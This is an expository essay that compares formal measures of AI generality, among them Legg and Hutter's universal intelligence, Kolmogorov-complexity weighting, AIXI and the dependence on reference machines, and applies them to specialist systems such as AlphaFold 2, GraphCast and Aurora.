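# Formal measures of generality and how they classify specialist AI systems

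## What a measure of generality has to do, and the systems it is tried on

A measure of generality scores or ranks AI systems by how widely or how evenly they perform across tasks. One proposed measure averages a system's scores over every environment that a computer could simulate. Others count the tasks it covers, or assess how even its scores are, how efficiently it learns something new, how well it handles tasks outside its training, how few resources its developers need to adapt it, or how far a single statistical factor accounts for its test results. The European Union has put one test of generality into law.

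These measures can disagree, and specialist systems help show where. A specialist system performs very well in one domain, often at a superhuman level. The best-known example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins; others include the weather models GraphCast and Aurora. It takes some work to say what "narrow" means for these systems, though most people would call all three narrow. AlphaFold 2 handles proteins from all kinds of organisms, and versions of Aurora forecast air pollution and ocean waves as well as weather.

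### Capability and generality

Capability is how well a system performs, or how hard the problems are that it can solve, and it is different from generality. Suppose a chess engine that beats every human player and a mediocre all-rounder are each scored from 0 to 100 on five tasks: chess, translation, arithmetic, summarising a document and planning a route. The engine gets 100 for chess and 0 for the rest, while the all-rounder gets 30 on each. The engine is far more capable at chess, yet few people would hesitate to call the all-rounder more general.

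A program that gets 60 on each of the five scores twice as high as the all-rounder. It is more capable but equally general, because its scores are no more widely or evenly spread. A plain average doesn't separate capability from generality, since it rises from 30 to 60 even though only capability has changed.

### Tasks and the weights on them

A task is a set of inputs together with a rule for scoring outputs. In protein structure prediction the inputs are amino-acid sequences, and the rule compares the predicted position of each atom with the position that experimenters found. A task distribution is a set of tasks with a weight for each, where the weights add up to 1. The average score of a system over the distribution is then

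S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where sᵢ is its score on task i and wᵢ is the weight of that task. The weights can decide the result. If chess carries weight w, the engine averages 100w and the all-rounder averages 30 whatever the weights are, so the engine comes out ahead as soon as w exceeds 0.3.

Anyone who wants to weight tasks must first count them, which requires task individuation, or deciding whether two problems count as one task or two. The protein field hasn't settled this even for its own problems. Its main competition, CASP, is a blind test held every two years on unpublished structures. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, report that the seventeenth round, in Rome in late 2026, had separate rankings for single chains, for complexes of several chains, for complexes from the immune system, for the number of copies of each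 chain in a complex, and for judging the accuracy of other predictions. These could be counted as five tasks or as one.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Someone has to choose the weights, and one influential idea is to let simplicity choose them, so that simpler tasks count for more. That needs a definition of simplicity. The usual candidate is Kolmogorov complexity, after the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a given reference machine, where the reference machine is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. For a string x and a reference machine U,

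K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

where |p| is the length of the program p.

A program like "print 01 half a million times" produces a string of a million alternating bits, so on any ordinary machine the string's complexity is tiny compared with its length. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are too few short programs to cover most strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits. The first million binary digits of π show no obvious pattern, but a short program generates them, so their complexity is low even though they look random.

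Two properties of this definition make it hard to build a measure on. First, changing the reference machine shifts a string's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which depends on the two machines and not on the string. This shift hardly matters for very long strings, but for short ones it can outweigh everything else. Second, no program can compute K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order, find the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits, and print it. That program would itself be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. One can still get an upper bound by compressing the string and adding the length of the decompression program to the length of the compressed file.

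### AlphaFold 2, GraphCast and Aurora

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and finding that shape in the laboratory can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, which takes the protein's amino-acid sequence, an alignment of sequences from its evolutionary relatives and, where they exist, known structures of similar proteins. It outputs the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen, with an estimate of reliability for each amino acid. The team at DeepMind trained it on structures from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental results, with a cut-off date of 30 April 2018. They also used a first version of the network to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, and drew three quarters of the final version's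 training examples from those predictions.

The accuracy figure usually quoted for AlphaFold 2 comes from CASP14, in 2020, where its median error along the protein's backbone, measured over the best-fitting 95% of it, was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best entrant. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre; a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) On 3,144 newer protein chains with no close match in the training set, the median error was 1.46 ångströms. Even within its domain, accuracy drops when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and it is much worse for chains that get their shape mainly from contact with other, different chains. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million predicted structures.

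GraphCast uses a similar kind of tool to forecast the weather. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, represent the weather as 227 numbers (temperature, wind, humidity and so on, at the surface and at 37 levels of the atmosphere) for each of about a million points on a global grid. The network takes the present state and the state six hours earlier, and outputs the state six hours ahead. Its output goes back in as input, so forty steps make a ten-day forecast. The training data were 39 years (1979 to 2017) of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). In the paper's tests, GraphCast had lower error than HRES, the centre's best single physics-based forecast, on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. Most of the exceptions were in the stratosphere, which carried the least weight in training.

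Microsoft's Aurora also learns to predict the next six hours, but its developers trained it in two phases. Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024), in *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, first pretrained a network of 1.3 billion parameters (GraphCast has 36.7 million) on over a million hours of forecasts, weather reconstructions and climate simulations, mostly of the atmosphere. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on smaller datasets for air quality, ocean waves, cyclone tracks and high-resolution weather. In all four areas, the fine-tuned versions beat existing operational systems on most of the targets they checked. Aurora's encoder accepts different sets of variables at different resolutions, which GraphCast's fixed grid does not allow. At GraphCast's own resolution, a fine-tuned Aurora beat GraphCast on over 91% of targets.

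None of the three is the best in its field any more. AlphaFold 3 extended the approach to proteins bound to other kinds of molecule, and in February 2026 the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, which more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard benchmark of how proteins and small molecules fit together. In May the research organisation Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2, another structure predictor, and ESMC, a language model it trained on some 2.8 billion protein sequences. The team that took several first places at the 2026 CASP round used a framework that runs several prediction engines side by side and picks the best structure from their output.

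Weather models have changed at least as much. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) presents its model as the new state of the art for probabilistic forecasts in GraphCast's range. The model starts a new forecast every hour and reads satellite images directly. It produces 64 alternative forecasts for the next 15 days and can give the temperature at any point on the globe. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) is an experimental model that forecasts up to six weeks ahead. The newer specialist systems take in more kinds of data and answer more kinds of question than the older ones, so a judgment on GraphCast does not automatically apply to WeatherNext 3. AlphaFold 2, GraphCast and the original Aurora are still useful reference points because their developers described them in detail and they no longer change.

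### A general model for contrast

At the other end stands a model like Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. It takes text and images and produces text, computer code and instructions to other software. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists some results from testing before release: software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, the solution of two open problems in the physics of black holes, and a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. (Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model without Fable's strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology.)

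Fable 5.2 can also predict protein structures, with limited accuracy. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked twelve coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to predict structures from the 2024 CASP round without using other neural networks. The benchmark scores each prediction from 0 to 100 by how much of the predicted chain lies close to the real one. The best agent, Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 when it could search databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it could not. With the databases, the agents scored close to AlphaFold 3 on proteins that had a close relative of known structure. When a search found no such relative, they scored less than half as high as AlphaFold 3.

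Fable 5.2 probably did not pick this up from general reading, which makes the contrast with AlphaFold 2 less clear. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave models the beginning of little-studied bacterial proteins and asked for the next amino acid. Of the frontier models tested, only the latest Claude models could predict it, and Fable 5.2 beat every open protein language model in the comparison. The prediction also worked on 56 proteins first made public in August 2026, so it is hard to attribute the result to memory of those particular sequences. Ouyang, in the December 2026 post *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, is more sceptical about folding itself. He tested whether the earlier Mythos 5.1 could fold proteins as a human expert would, and concluded that it relies on recall. Either way, a general model can have a good deal of specialist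 training, so training on a specialist's data can't be what makes a system narrow.

### Where one system ends and another begins

So far "the system" has meant whatever has a name, which is too loose for measurement. For AlphaFold 2, a sensible minimum is the frozen network, whose trained weights no longer change, together with the software that searches databases for the protein's relatives. The network alone is the smallest thing the name could mean, but it needs the search. When Jumper and colleagues removed two of the databases, average accuracy on the CASP14 proteins fell by 6.1 points out of 100.

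One can also define the system as the network plus its training pipeline, which includes the architecture, the learning procedure and the data. This choice is hard to avoid with Aurora, because the name covers several sets of weights. *Xaurora* (2026), a project that turns Aurora into a generator of many possible forecasts, lists three public versions: a small one, a large pretrained one, and the large one after fine-tuning for operational weather forecasts. If each frozen version counts as a separate system, each does one fairly specific job, but if Aurora is the pretrained model plus the procedure for adapting it, it covers four fields and perhaps others that nobody has tried. In *AgentFold* (2026), the pipeline that makes the specialist also includes a language-model agent, which repeatedly rewrites and tests the code of a folding model called ESM-Fold, going through about 80 variants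 and 5,000 hours of processor time.

A general agent can also call AlphaFold as a tool. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that people use the word "agent" for systems that call tools, systems that pursue a goal over many steps and systems that adapt over time, although each needs a different kind of test. If the tool counts as part of the system, Fable 5.2 with AlphaFold attached can match AlphaFold on proteins and do everything else too, so the specialist has no advantage left. If the tool is not counted, Fable 5.2 has only its own scores, 56.9 with databases and 24.1 without. Zheng and colleagues had to settle this before testing, and they did so by stipulating that the system could use no other neural networks and could use databases in only one condition.

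I don't think there is one right boundary.

 

An employer who wants structures predicted will count the tools as part of the system, while someone who wants to know what the model has learned will leave them out. It would be a mistake to change this boundary in the middle of a comparison, for instance by comparing an agent with all its tools to a frozen network. Some measures also require a particular choice. A measure of learning efficiency can't be applied to a frozen network, because the network no longer learns, while a test of zero-shot transfer (performance on something the system was not trained for) requires the weights to stay fixed.

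### Four requirements

A good measure of generality should rank the clear cases sensibly and be possible to estimate in practice. Its result should not depend on how the tasks are described or on an arbitrary choice of reference. It is easy to meet some of these requirements by giving up on others. For example, a measure that gives every system a score of 1 meets all of them except the first, but is useless because it doesn't distinguish between systems.

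Only some comparisons have a clear answer. A measure should rank both Fable 5.2 and the mediocre all-rounder as more general than a chess engine. Neither AlphaFold 2 nor GraphCast is clearly more general than the other, so a measure isn't wrong just because it ranks one of them first. The comparison between Aurora and GraphCast is an intermediate case. Most people would expect Aurora to rank as more general, but less strongly if "Aurora" means a single fine-tuned version.

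Simple measures have trouble when the same tasks are described differently. With the five tasks above and equal weights, the chess engine loses to the all-rounder by 20 to 30. If we split chess into openings, middlegames and endgames, and both programs score on each part as they did on the whole, there are seven tasks and the engine gets 100 on three of them. It then wins by 43 to 30, although neither program has changed. Similarly, weather forecasting can be one task or as many tasks as there are cells on a forecaster's scorecard.

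Nearly every measure also compares systems against a standard, such as a reference machine, a chosen set of tasks or human scores. Such a measure can still be sound. For example, a hospital can weight tasks by how often its staff perform them and get a good measure of how widely useful a system is there. The choice of standard becomes a problem when two equally defensible options produce opposite rankings.

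We can't expect to compute a measure of generality exactly, but a bound or an estimate with a known error would be enough. Specialist systems raise a more basic practical problem because they accept only certain kinds of input. AlphaFold 2 takes amino-acid sequences, so it can't be given a chess position or a paragraph to translate. A tester could score it zero on all such tasks, which would make it about as narrow as a system can be, or average only over the tasks it accepts, where it does very well. Someone could also build a converter that turns other problems into a form the network can take, but then part of the credit would belong to the converter.

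## Universal intelligence as average performance over all computable environments

Universal intelligence is the broadest of the formal measures. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) informally defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then expressed each part of the definition mathematically. They took "a wide range" to mean every environment a computer could simulate. An agent's universal intelligence, written Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is in effect an average of its results across all these environments, weighted toward the simpler ones.

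Legg and Hutter, who invented the measure nearly twenty years ago, still use it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report they co-authored, takes the measure as its reference point for what general intelligence means, though it says it does not apply the measure literally.

### Agents, environments and rewards

The framework comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends a perception, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats without end. Formally, an agent π is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given everything that has happened so far, and an environment μ is a rule that does the same for each possible perception. The reward indicates how well the agent is doing, so the tester doesn't have to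 explain the goal in words, much as an animal trainer uses food to teach a trick.

Legg and Hutter give the example of a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up (0, 1 or 2) and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the result of the toss is the observation, and the dollar won is the reward. With fair coins the best strategy is to guess 1 every time, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, another guess may do better, and a good agent would notice this after enough tosses.

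To score an agent in one environment, we add up its rewards. Over an endless game that sum could be infinite. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards, multiplying the reward i steps ahead by γⁱ for some γ below 1. But then the result depends on γ: at 0.95, an agent gains very little by planning more than about 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter wanted a single measure with no such setting, so they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value of agent π in environment μ is then simply its expected total reward:

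V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] ≤ 1

The coin game breaks this rule because its total payout can grow without limit. It satisfies the rule if the prize in round k is 2⁻ᵏ dollars, since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses 1 then has a value of 0.5.

No single environment is enough to measure intelligence, however well someone designs it. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) proves this for environments without randomness. For any agent in any such environment, another agent can earn the same reward by ignoring its observations and replaying the first agent's actions from a list. Similarly, a file of stored answers could match AlphaFold 2's score on a fixed list of proteins.

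### Why simple environments weigh more

Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate. These environments can be random. A fair coin toss qualifies because a very short program can calculate the odds, even though no program can predict the result. There are infinitely many of these environments, so some must count for more than others, because giving them all the same positive weight would make the total infinite.

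Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but anyone who answered 58 in an intelligence test would lose the mark. Legg and Hutter conclude that a measure of intelligence should, on average, reward agents for preferring simple explanations.

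Intelligence leads to success only on average. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man offers a player banknotes one at a time, handing over each note if the player says yes and keeping it if the player says no. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but this time the man pulls out a gun and shoots. A less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might have said no and lived. Saying yes was still the intelligent choice given what the player knew, and a measure that averages over many environments can give credit for it.

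The weight of an environment is 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the rule that defines it. Each extra bit halves the weight. A 10-bit environment has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit one about one in a million. Universal intelligence is the weighted sum of the agent's values over the set E of all admissible environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

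The reference machine must be prefix-free, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of a longer valid program. This guarantees that the weights add up to at most 1, so Υ lies between 0 and 1. The weights also depend on the choice of reference machine, so any worked example has to assume an ordinary one.

An environment can be complex without being difficult. Legg and Hutter imagine one with an intricate structure that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. They weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor is about which model of the world to believe, and an agent can often do well without a correct model.

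A problem can also be simple to describe but hard to solve once computing time matters. The rules of chess fit in a fairly short program, and so does a perfect chess player that searches every possible game to the end, but no computer could finish that search. Υ does not penalize running time. Legg and Hutter defend this by saying that if a new kind of computer made brute force practical, they would find it odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) criticizes the weighting for giving the simplest problems a very high weight and for using complexity in place of an actual measure of difficulty.

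In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) object to the appeal to Occam's razor. They welcome judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simple environments are likelier than complex ones. They also find the word "simplicity" too vague, a problem that Kolmogorov complexity resolves once someone has fixed a reference machine. The objection about likelihood is harder to answer. For infinitely many weights to have a finite total, nearly all must be tiny, so most environments must count for very little. This mathematical requirement gives no reason to think that the environments a system will actually meet are the simple ones.

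### Deep Blue, a simple learner and AIXI

Υ cannot be calculated exactly because it depends on K, which is not computable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore calls it a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Some agents can still be compared by argument, as Legg and Hutter do for a series of them.

An agent that acts at random ranks near the bottom, though it still scores above zero because some environments give reward whatever the agent does. A very basic learner ranks next. It keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action it took after each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best average for the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. Almost every environment has some regularity that the table can capture, so this learner beats random play nearly everywhere.

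More memory and some planning raise the score further. One of Legg and Hutter's environments gives a reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one. The basic learner can't exploit this because it doesn't relate one action to the last, but a version whose table goes back two steps can. Another environment is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small immediate reward, while climbing gives none until the agent slides down and receives sixteen times as much. An agent has to look two steps ahead to find that climbing is better.

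Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has very low universal intelligence. Its value in the chess environment is very high, but that environment has a tiny weight because chess is complex compared with games like the slide. Its value in other environments is low because it only plays chess. It scores lower than the basic learner because it misses even trivial regularities in the simplest environments. Legg and Hutter think this is the right result, because if the rules of chess changed, Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reprogrammed it, while Kasparov would still be a formidable player.

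AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about which environment it is in, with a starting probability of 2^(−K(μ)). After each perception it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so hypotheses that predicted the perception badly become less probable. It then considers all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No agent can have a higher Υ than AIXI, because AIXI's starting probabilities are the same as the weights in Υ. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that this holds when AIXI and the measure share a reference machine. No computer can run AIXI, because it needs the exact value of K, which is not computable.

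AIXI is the best agent on average, but not in every environment. Genewein and colleagues point out that a more specialised algorithm may beat it on a particular set of benchmarks, and that AIXI is only certain to win once the set is broad enough. An AIXI with no training data would have little information for predicting the structure of its first protein, while AlphaFold 2 has already learned from the Protein Data Bank. AlphaFold 2 could well do better on that task and still have a far lower Υ.

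### AlphaFold 2 and the weather models as agents

AlphaFold 2 is a predictor, not an agent, and does not respond to rewards. To give it a Υ value, someone has to write a software wrapper that connects it to an environment. The framework allows this. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, lists sequence prediction and supervised learning among the problems it covers, and Alexander gives protein folding as an example of something an environment could reward.

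The protein environment could work as follows:

1. The environment picks a protein and sends its amino-acid sequence as the observation.
2. The wrapper passes the sequence to AlphaFold 2, including its database search, and returns the predicted structure as the action.
3. The environment compares the prediction with the true structure and scores its accuracy from 0 to 1. For the kth protein, it multiplies this score by 2⁻ᵏ and pays the result as the reward.

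If the environment picks its proteins at random from some collection, V is just the expected accuracy on that collection. Suppose it is 0.9.

The next step is to multiply V by the weight. If the shortest program for this environment is 1,000 bits long, the weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, about 10⁻³⁰¹, and even perfect predictions could add no more than that to Υ. The shortest program is probably longer than this, which would make AlphaFold 2's contribution even smaller. Writing down one typical sequence of 300 amino acids takes about 1,300 bits, and the program also has to contain the true structures or a simulation of the physics that produces them. Counting many protein environments, with different proteins and scoring rules, doesn't raise the total much. If their shortest programs all begin with the same 1,000 bits, their combined weight is still at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

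GraphCast fits the same pattern. The observation is its usual input, the action is its six-hour forecast, and the reward is the forecast's accuracy. Because GraphCast learned the Earth's weather, the environment's program has to simulate an atmosphere, which might take a fairly short program, and also describe the Earth's coastlines, its mountains and the state of its air on some starting day. If this takes 10,000 bits, perfect forecasts add at most about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ to GraphCast's universal intelligence score.

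With numbers like these, a specialist's skill hardly affects how it compares with other specialists. If the program for the weather were ten bits longer than the program for proteins, a perfect weather model would gain less from its own domain than a protein model with 0.1% accuracy would gain from proteins. Breadth across a few domains also has little effect. Suppose Aurora's four fields each take 1,000 bits and a wrapper picks the right fine-tuned version for each. Together they add at most 2⁻⁹⁹⁸, compared with 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for one field. Aurora would score higher than a single-field model, as most people would expect, but the difference is so small that almost any other difference between the two wrappers could reverse the order.

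Like Deep Blue, all three systems appear to be narrow, because their domains carry almost no weight and they do nothing useful elsewhere. Genewein and colleagues reach a similar judgment informally, naming AlphaFold as a system that is superhuman in a single domain and therefore not a general superintelligence.

### How much the wrapper contributes

The formal verdict on AlphaFold 2 is less certain than it seems, because its score depends largely on the wrapper that turns it into an agent. An agent must have a rule for acting in every environment, and AlphaFold 2 has one only for amino-acid sequences. Whoever writes the wrapper has to decide how it responds to all other inputs, and environments that produce those inputs account for nearly all of the score.

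Suppose the wrapper sends amino-acid sequences to AlphaFold 2 and responds to anything else with one fixed action. It earns nothing in the environment that rewards only a change of action. Now suppose someone replaces the fixed action with the two-step table learner. If that environment takes 30 bits to describe, the learner can add up to 2⁻³⁰ to Υ there, or about one billionth. Even a small fraction of this is more than 10²⁹⁰ times as much as AlphaFold 2 could ever add by predicting proteins. The learner also earns rewards in many other simple environments. By Legg and Hutter's reasoning, Υ rises, although the system's protein predictions do not change.

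Suppose we replace AlphaFold 2 in the fixed-action wrapper with a program that outputs random coordinates. Nothing changes outside the protein environments, so Υ falls by no more than about 10⁻³⁰¹. We therefore can't tell from a low Υ whether a system is a superhuman specialist or useless. A useless protein model with a table learner attached would score higher than a working AlphaFold 2 without one.

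In a later version of the measure, the useful and the useless system get the same score. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) lets environments punish as well as reward, so rewards run from −1 to 1. Every environment then has a mirror image in which the sign of every reward is reversed. The paper shows that one can choose the reference machine so that each environment and its mirror image are equally complex and therefore have the same weight. An agent that ignores its rewards behaves identically in both, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other, and its universal intelligence is exactly 0.

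The wrapped AlphaFold 2 with its fixed action is an agent of this kind. Its weights are frozen, and it predicts the same structure for a sequence regardless of the reward it received for the last one. It therefore ties with an agent that repeats one action forever, and so does GraphCast. This result is partly reasonable, because AlphaFold 2 would still predict accurately in the mirror image of the protein environment, where accurate predictions lose points. But its developers chose the goal in advance and built the system to meet it, so not responding to a reversal of the goal is not much of a fault in a protein model. Frozen weights alone don't lead to a score of 0, because a language model such as Claude Fable 5.2 can read its earlier rewards as part of its input and change what it does next.

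In one of Alexander's constructions for combining agents, a team acts as agent A if the first observation is an even number and as agent B if it is odd, much as a wrapper sends some inputs to AlphaFold 2 and the rest to a learner. He leaves open whether, under Υ, replacing both members of a team with better ones always gives a better team. He also proposes comparing agents by a method in which each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earns more reward in it, regardless of the margin. Under that method, a team of this kind always ties with one of its members, so either the learner or AlphaFold 2 would make no difference to the combined agent's ranking.

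Scoring the training pipeline instead of the frozen network might avoid the problem. Genewein and colleagues recommend something like this for language models. They argue that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so one should compare it with a model's architecture and training algorithm, or else compare the trained model with an AIXI that has seen the same data. For AlphaFold 2, this would mean placing the untrained network in each environment and adding up its rewards as it learns. But its training procedure learns from correct structures, and a reward shows only how good a guess was. Someone would have to write more software to turn rewards into training examples. Aurora's pipeline can adapt to new variables, but it also needs correct answers to learn from. Until someone specifies that software, the definition does not give either pipeline a score.

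### Alexander's objection about simple environments

The wrapper matters so much because simple environments dominate the sum. Alexander objects to Υ in general for this reason. He writes that almost all environments have a complexity of more than 100 bits (about a dozen characters of text), yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in environments of 100 bits or fewer. On this view, Υ measures skill in very simple environments, and most of what people want from an intelligent system has almost no effect on the score.

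The objection is largely right, but the figure of 100 bits is misleading. Each environment above that limit has a weight of less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, but there are a great many of them. For example, a 30-bit game could begin by displaying a string of 200 binary digits unrelated to the rewards. The game would then have 2²⁰⁰ versions, one for each possible string. If the instruction to display a string takes another 20 bits, a typical version has a complexity of about 250 bits and a weight of about 2⁻²⁵⁰. The combined weight of all the versions is then about 2⁻⁵⁰, which is far more than 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

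So complex environments can matter substantially in total. In this example, they matter only because they are simple games with irrelevant additions, and an agent that can play the simple game can usually play the version with additions. Versions of the protein-folding environment with irrelevant additions, however, still need the original 1,000 bits, so their combined weight stays at about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ or less. Most of the score therefore depends on environments with a simple underlying structure, whether or not the whole environment is simple, and a specialist in a complex domain still ranks at the bottom.

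### General intelligence and usefulness

Legg and Hutter can reply that they meant Υ to measure general intelligence, not usefulness. They say that an agent that can exploit basic regularities in many environments should rank above a machine that fails outside one small domain. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI does not need to be general to be groundbreaking and powerful. Someone who agrees can accept AlphaFold 2's low Υ without thinking less of the system.

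This reply answers the complaint that Υ fails to separate a superhuman specialist from a useless system, because neither is general and a measure of generality need not distinguish them. It also partly answers the wrapper problem, since a protein model with a learner attached can do more kinds of thing than a protein model alone. But it doesn't provide a score for AlphaFold 2 itself. Υ ranks complete agents, and AlphaFold 2 becomes one only when someone adds a wrapper, which then accounts for nearly all of the score. The same problem applies to Deep Blue, which Legg and Hutter rank on the assumption that it does nothing sensible outside chess. That assumption is fair for the machine IBM built but would be false if a table learner were added.

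Genewein and colleagues leave open whether "general" should mean all computable environments. They acknowledge the criticism that average performance over every computable world may not be what matters for building systems that are useful in this one. They suggest that the set could be restricted to tasks of present and future human interest, or that such tasks could be given more weight. But they warn that excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees.

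*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) proposes a milder change, which is to measure complexity relative to what is already known about the world. The shortest program for an environment could then draw on a body of knowledge without having to contain it. With the Protein Data Bank as background, the program for the protein environment would not have to include the structures, and its length might fall from 1,000 bits to 200. The most that proteins could add to AlphaFold 2's score would then rise from about 10⁻³⁰¹ to about 10⁻⁶⁰. A 30-bit game that rewards changing one's action would still count about 10⁵¹ times as much as proteins.

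## The choice of reference machine and attempts to run the test

The comparison of AlphaFold 2 with a table learner assumed an ordinary reference machine. Changing the machine shifts a string's complexity by only a fixed number of bits, because any universal machine can run an interpreter for any other. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, write the result as

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c(U, V) for every string x

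where c(U, V) is the length of the longer of the two interpreters. This shift matters little for long strings, but Υ is much more sensitive to it.

### How a constant shift can reverse a ranking

Υ uses program lengths as exponents, so changing an environment's program length by c bits multiplies or divides its weight by 2ᶜ. Switching reference machines can change the lengths by different amounts for different environments. Suppose agent A earns 1 in a maze and 0 in a card game, while agent B does the opposite. On a machine where the maze takes 20 bits and the card game 30, A scores about a thousand times as much as B across the two environments. On a machine that swaps the two lengths, B leads by the same factor, although each length has changed by only ten bits.

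Real interpreters are far longer than ten bits. The table learner led AlphaFold 2 because its weight was 2⁻³⁰ against 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. That is a difference of 970 bits in description length, or about 120 characters of text, and an interpreter for one programming language written in another is usually longer than that. The theorem therefore allows the opposite ranking. The learner stays ahead on ordinary languages only because none of them shortens the description of proteins by that much.

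Ordinary programming languages are also biased, though less so. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* points out that a Lisp-like machine would favour environments built from lists, while a Prolog-like one would favour environments with logical rules. Such biases could easily change which of two specialists ranks higher, since ten bits are enough to put a weather specialist above or below a protein specialist.

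The choice of machine matters much less in pure prediction. When Solomonoff's universal predictor (the predictive half of AIXI) guesses the next bit of a computable sequence, its number of mistakes is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity, so changing the machine raises that limit by at most a fixed number. The predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so it can correct a bad starting assumption. But an agent sees only the results of its own actions. If its starting assumptions keep it from trying something, it may never find out that they were wrong.

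### Leike and Hutter's results

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, worked out how much the machine can matter. They consider weights w that are positive for every environment and add up to at most 1, and call such a set of weights a universal prior. Each reference machine supplies one. They also discount later rewards, so that every value V lies between 0 and 1. Universal intelligence under the prior w is then

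Υ_w(π) = Σ w(μ) · V(π, μ)

They prove the following for any margin ε above zero, however small:

- For any computable policy π (a rule for choosing actions that a program can carry out), there is a universal prior w with Υ_w(π) > max Υ_w − ε, where max Υ_w is the highest score any agent can reach under w.
- For AIXI built on any given prior, there is another universal prior w with Υ_w(AIXI) ≤ ε, even though max Υ_w ≥ 1 − ε.

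The result about AIXI has a short proof. AIXI must take some first action, say "left". Some environment gives a reward of 0 forever to any agent that starts with "left" and 1 forever to any other agent. If this environment has a weight of 1 − ε and all the others share the remaining ε, AIXI scores at most ε, while an agent that starts with "right" scores at least 1 − ε.

The result about computable policies depends on what Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic prior. Let π be the policy to favour, and let ξ be the mixture of all environments under some ordinary prior. The proof goes as follows:

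1. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent does what π would do. The first time the agent does anything else, ν pays 0 forever.
2. Form a new mixture, ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. It still gives every environment some weight, so it counts as universal.
3. An agent that has followed π so far can't tell ν from ξ, because both have predicted everything equally well. Its belief in ν therefore stays at 1/(1 + ε), however long it observes.
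4. If the agent now departs from π, it gets nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ. Its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
5. If it keeps following π, it gets whatever π would earn in ξ. As long as that is more than ε, following π is the best it can do.

Because of discounting, rewards after some step k hardly count. One can choose the prior so that the best agent copies π for the first k steps, and its score is then only slightly higher than π's.

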